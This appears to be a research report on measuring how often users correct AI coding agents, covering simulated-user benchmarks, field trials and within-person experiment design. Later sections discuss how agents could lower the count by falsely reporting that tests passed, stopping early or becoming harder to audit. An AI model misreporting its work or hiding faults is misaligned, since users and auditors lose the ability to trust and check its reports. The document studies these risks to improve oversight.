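Wu and colleagues built SWE-Together from 11,260 recorded sessions, of which only 109 became tasks. They kept sessions from public repositories in which the user sent several messages, the agent did most of the coding, and the original files were recoverable. They dropped work that depended on outside systems, such as a live service or private passwords.

A new agent starts with the restored files and the user's first message. The simulated user has a list of the original user's later messages and the circumstances that prompted each one. After each of the agent's turns, the simulated user either sends a message or stays silent. For example, if the original user objected when the agent deleted a test, the simulated user should object only if the new agent deletes it too. At the end, another language model judges the code against a fixed list of goals.

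The best agent, Claude Opus 4.8, passed 63% of attempts and needed an average of 1.38 corrections, counting each nudge as a fifth of a correction. The weakest, MiniMax-2.7, passed 40% and needed 2.17 corrections. The code from the original sessions passed only about 78% of the time, partly because some goals, such as explaining a change to the user, can't be met by code alone.

*SWE-INTERACT* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) takes 25 tasks from each of three existing coding benchmarks and gives the full requirements to a simulated user. Only the user's manner, modelled on the "expert nitpicker" style in SWE-chat, comes from real sessions. The simulated user opens with a vague request, inspects the agent's files, and reveals the requirements bit by bit. The benchmarks' own checks then score the final code.

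| Agent | Solved, all requirements at the start | Solved, with a simulated user | Exchanges, Opus 4.7 as user | Exchanges, GPT-5.5 as user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 50.7% | 26.7% | 6.9 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48.0% | 24.7% | 7.0 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29.3% | 17.3% | 6.5 | 9.9 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.3% | 14.7% | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.3% | 18.8% | 7.8 | 14.7 |

The two best agents solved about half as many tasks when they had to learn the requirements from a simulated user. A language model identified the causes of failure, and about a third of them were forgotten requirements. Another 12% were requirements the user had never mentioned, so those failures weren't the agent's fault.

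The exchanges include new requirements as well as complaints, so their number isn't a count of corrections. It also depends heavily on which model plays the user. Replacing Opus 4.7 with GPT-5.5 in that role raised the number of exchanges by 50% to 90% for four of the five agents, so comparing counts from tests with different simulated users makes little sense.

### Checking a simulated user against real ones

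One check on simulated users is whether people can tell them from real ones. Wu and colleagues showed four people pairs of sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and asked which user was real. The participants chose the simulated user in 46% of 312 judgments, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

A simulated user can sound real and still respond to a careless agent much as it would to a careful one. Kim and colleagues tested for this with 89 recorded sessions. They listed the agent actions that each real user had objected to, then replayed the session with a simulated user and two agents, one told to repeat those actions and the other told to avoid them. If the simulated user is good, the careful agent should usually score higher on success adjusted for the number of messages.

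With SWE-Together's simulated user, the careful agent won 55.6% of the comparisons, which could be chance. With Kim and colleagues' simulated user, it won 66.3%. In 96% of replays, SWE-Together's simulated user let the agent carry on at least once where the real user had stepped in, mostly because none of its scripted messages fitted what the new agent had done. Kim and colleagues were comparing their own design with competing designs, and 66% is still modest when the other agent was told to repeat known mistakes. Even so, this test is more relevant to correction burden than asking whether the simulated user's messages sound human.

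Sixteen people also judged simulated versions of themselves. They marked 49% of the replies as sounding like them, 38% as partly like them, and 13% as unlike them. Three found that their simulated self kept insisting on something they would have dropped, which would inflate a correction count.

The largest comparison of simulated users with real people comes from customer service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 simulated users do the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated users tended to be more polite, gave more information at once, and were less likely to accuse the agent of anything. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Telling one simulated user to behave more like the people in the study made some of its behavior more realistic, but it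 matched them less well overall. The results may not apply to coding, where nobody has run a comparison of this size.

The errors can also differ between groups of users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent's success rates with simulated and real users differed by an average of 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. An agent that ranks first with a simulated user might therefore not be the best for everyone.

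Simulated users don't get tired or bored, and they don't give up or change their standards unless someone designs them to. Kim and colleagues had their simulated users abandon a request after several turns without progress. *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (2025) adds impatience and complaints. Brehme, Steenhoek and Breu (2026), in *SWE-DIVE*, include a user who changes their mind, but have tried this on only 11 tasks.

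This steadiness helps when comparing agents, because the simulated user doesn't become less careful after a long run of good work. But the correction count is closer to an attentive person's than a tired person's. Kim and colleagues' simulated user reads every command and its result, whereas a real user may skim them. Researchers could make a simulated user miss a growing share of faults as the session goes on, using detection rates measured in people.

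Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated users for broad comparisons, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds.

### Field trials

A field trial randomly assigns versions of an agent while people do their ordinary work. *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that watches Meta's coding agent for problems such as ignored instructions and repeated failed commands. When it finds one, it sends the agent advice that the user doesn't see. For 15 days, the program ran on half of the traffic.

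Engineers intervened 4.2% less often per session when the program was on (p = 0.014). That p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 8%. The share of tool calls that failed also fell slightly, from 5.29% to 5.07%.

The drop in interventions is small compared with the program's apparent effect on the agent. A language model judged that the agent recovered in 91% of the conversations where it received advice once. In a separate test, the share of checks that found a problem fell by 19%, from 18.6% to 15.1%. Perhaps engineers intervene mostly for other reasons, or the agent would often have recovered anyway. Nanda and colleagues saw cases where it had already recovered before the advice arrived. The trial's published measures don't include the quality of the finished code, so it's also possible that engineers intervened less because they noticed fewer faults.

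Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, measured satisfaction instead of interventions, using a method called PULSE. Their software assigned a version of the coding agent OpenHands to each new conversation, and users could rate its work from one to five stars. Users rated only about 5% of more than 36,000 sessions. A statistical model predicted the other ratings from 15 features, such as the tone of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded code to the shared repository. PULSE combines the two:

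estimate = R + λ × (P_unrated − P_rated)

*R* is the average real rating, and the two *P*s are the average predicted ratings for unrated and rated sessions. λ sets how much weight the predictions get. Suppose the real ratings average 4.1 stars, and the model predicts an average of 3.8 for the unrated sessions and 4.0 for the rated ones. With λ = 0.5, the estimate is 4.1 + 0.5 × (3.8 − 4.0) = 4.0.

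Adding the predictions made the confidence intervals about 40% narrower on average. In a comparison of Claude Sonnet 4 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the ratings alone gave an interval from −4% to 12% for the difference in satisfaction. With the predictions, the interval was 2% to 8%, enough to conclude that users preferred Claude Sonnet 4.

The predictions correlated only weakly (0.29) with the real ratings of individual sessions. That makes PULSE less efficient, but it doesn't bias the estimate. A more serious problem is that the method treats the rated sessions as a random sample, although users decide which ones to rate. Someone measuring corrections could avoid this by having people audit a random 5% of sessions and a language model label all of them. The same formula would then estimate the number of violations, including those that users missed.

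Random assignment also doesn't keep people equally watchful. They may start out that way, but an agent that writes confident reports could make its users check less carefully. In the PULSE trial, one person could also get different versions in different conversations, so a bad experience with one could make them check the next more carefully.

### Within-person experiments

In a *crossed design*, each person uses both agents, and the experimenter decides the order and the tasks. With two agents and two matched sets of tasks, four groups cover every combination:

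| Group | First | Second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent A, task set 1 | Agent B, task set 2 |
| 2 | Agent B, task set 1 | Agent A, task set 2 |
| 3 | Agent A, task set 2 | Agent B, task set 1 |
| 4 | Agent B, task set 2 | Agent A, task set 1 |

A fussy person will probably be fussy with both agents, so comparing the same person's corrections of each agent removes much of the difference between people. Having half the people start with each agent cancels out practice and tiredness if they affect both agents equally. It doesn't cancel out the lasting effects of using one agent, such as distrust after the first agent lied about running the tests. Leaving a day between sessions and clearing the agents' memories may reduce these effects.

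Hiding which agent is which also helps. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the 16 participants ranked three agents, then ranked them again after reading replays of their own sessions without knowing which agent was in which replay. Fourteen changed their ranking, and ten changed their first choice.

Even a perfectly balanced experiment can favour an agent whose faults are harder to notice. The experimenter should therefore check that people notice a similar share of each agent's faults, either by auditing the sessions or by planting the same faults in both agents' work.

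To estimate how many sessions this takes, suppose agent A gets five corrections per session, like the librarian's agent, and agent B gets four, which is 20% fewer. For an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5% significance level, the number of sessions needed with each agent is roughly:

n = 7.85 × (1/5 + 1/4 + 2φ) / (ln 0.8)²

The fractions 1/5 and 1/4 account for chance variation in small counts. φ measures how much sessions differ beyond that. It is the square of the standard deviation of the sessions' underlying correction rates, divided by the square of their mean. These values of φ are guesses:

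| What makes sessions differ | φ | Sessions with each agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance alone | 0 | 71 |
| Chance and tasks | 0.5 | 229 |
| Chance, tasks and people | 1 | 386 |

A crossed design removes most of the variation between people, so the middle row is the most relevant. The experiment would need about 460 sessions in total, or 920 hours at two hours per session. For example, 46 people could each do five sessions with each agent. If the agents got only 1 and 0.8 corrections per session, the experiment would need about 510 sessions with each agent instead of 230. A small pilot would give a better estimate of φ, and giving everyone similar tasks would lower φ.

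This kind of experiment can't detect small improvements. By the same formula, detecting a 4.2% drop like the one in the Wink trial would take about 10,000 sessions in each group if sessions averaged five corrections and φ were 1. Only a field trial with a lot of traffic could collect that many.

### How the count can fall without a better agent

A team that starts giving its agent routine work will probably make fewer corrections, even if the agent is the same. Repeating a fixed set of tasks with each new version would show whether easier work explains the drop. Reporting results by type of task also helps, because agents can rank differently on different types. In replays with five agents, Kim and colleagues found that GPT-6 Sol ranked first when none of the user's requests depended on events during the session. It ranked fourth when some did, such as when a failing test prompted a request.

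Fewer user messages don't always mean a lighter burden on the user. In the PULSE trial, conversations with GPT-5 had 32% fewer user messages than those with Claude Sonnet 4, but users rated GPT-5 7.8% lower, and it uploaded code 16% less often. Chen and colleagues conclude that users had often given up.

An agent can also need few corrections because it stops too soon. In SWE-INTERACT, Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, so it had the fewest exchanges with the user but also solved the fewest tasks. Dividing exchanges by solved tasks doesn't reveal the problem. With Opus 4.7 as the user, Kimi had about 20 exchanges per solved task, compared with about 30 for Claude Opus 4.8, because Kimi skipped most of the conversation on the tasks it failed. The share of tasks completed therefore has to appear next to the correction count.

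**An agent can lower its correction count by asking questions instead of making errors.** The librarian's agent could have asked "May I edit this migration file?" each time instead of editing it. That would have avoided the three corrections of instruction A (leave the migration files alone), but the librarian would have had to keep answering a question they had settled at turn 1. Nanda and colleagues note that their program's advice sometimes made the agent stop and ask the user, which added turns.

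Measuring the person's total time, including time spent answering questions, would reveal this. Answering twenty-five questions at a minute each takes longer than the librarian's five corrections. Some questions are worth that time, so a researcher could also count the questions that the person had already answered earlier in the session.

**Misleading reports of success.** The librarian corrected instruction B (run the tests before reporting success) at turns 5 and 9. If the agent had falsely claimed both times that the tests had passed, and the librarian had believed it, the count would have fallen from five corrections to three, although there would still have been seven violations. The second measure is the share of the agent's success claims that prove false when someone checks them against the log and the finished work in a random sample of sessions.

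Users of Claude Code now see far fewer permission prompts because the default is auto mode, in which a classifier checks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works "9x longer between interruptions" than under the previous default. This helps users, but it doesn't show that the agent makes fewer mistakes.

The same thing would happen in the sample session. The 40 permission prompts and five corrections stopped the work 45 times, or about once every 2.7 minutes. Without the prompts, the work would have stopped five times, or once every 24 minutes. That interval is also nine times as long, by coincidence, but the agent would have broken the same rules.

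Counting corrections separately from prompts would expose this, ideally with the same model before and after the change. The number of actions the classifier blocks is also useful, because the classifier now blocks some actions that people used to refuse. At Gusto, one of the companies Vorwerck describes, roughly 10% of session transcripts since mid-May 2026 included such a block. Auditors would still have to look for harmful actions the classifier let through.

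### The steerability proposal

A correction count doesn't show how well the agent responds to each correction. In their position paper on human-centred coding agents, Wang and colleagues propose measuring this as *steerability*. They divide an agent's work into stretches, each with a *control point* where the user can change what happens next, such as a choice between two designs. The user intervenes at a control point, and the researcher compares what the agent does with what it should have done:

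S = E[ sim(τ′, τ*) ]

τ′ is the agent's actual sequence of actions after the intervention, and τ* is a reference sequence that reflects the change the user intended. *sim* measures how similar they are, and *E* means the average over many interventions.

A second measure, *structural steerability*, compares the agent's control points with those an expert would choose. An agent would score badly if it asked about the colour of a button but deleted a database without asking.

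Arena's simpler measure of the same name is the share of corrections that lead to a fix the user accepts. The new proposal could give partial credit and would not depend on the user noticing a bad fix. But someone has to write the reference sequence, and there are often several good ways to carry out a correction. Wang and colleagues don't specify how to measure similarity between sequences or present any measurements of steerability.

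The result would also depend on how far the comparison runs. For the librarian's correction at turn 3, a comparison that stopped once the agent had restored the migration file would give a perfect score, but one that ran to turn 5 would include the next violation. To show whether corrections hold, the reference sequence has to include several later points where the agent could repeat the mistake.

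Steerability, like Arena's measure, leaves out how many corrections the agent needs. The same paper treats how often users have to intervene, and how much effort it takes them to judge the work, as separate questions. Steerability is therefore better used alongside the correction count than in place of it.

### Training an agent to minimise corrections

It may seem natural to train agents to need fewer corrections. But suppose an agent commits ten violations and its users notice and correct 40% of them. Training could halve the four corrections in two ways:

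| Change | Violations | Corrections | Unnoticed violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Half as many violations | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Half the detection rate | 10 | 2 | 8 |

Both changes would earn the same reward, although the second leaves the user worse off than before. If long, reassuring reports happened to get fewer corrections, training would make them more common, even without giving the agent a goal of deceiving anyone. It could also favour asking needless questions, avoiding difficult work, or stopping early.

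Penalising unfinished tasks and the user's total time would deal with some of these problems, but not hidden faults. For those, training would also need a large penalty for violations that users miss and auditors find. Suppose the agent loses one point for each correction, and auditors check 10% of sessions and find 57% of the missed violations in them, the average rate for software inspections. A missed violation then has a 5.7% chance of discovery, so its penalty would have to be more than 1/0.057, or about 17.5 points, for the agent to lose more, on average, by hiding a fault than by having it corrected.

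Even then, training would reward faults that both users and auditors miss. Some audits should therefore use different auditors or methods, and their results should be kept out of training, so that they can show whether the agent has improved or has only become harder to check.
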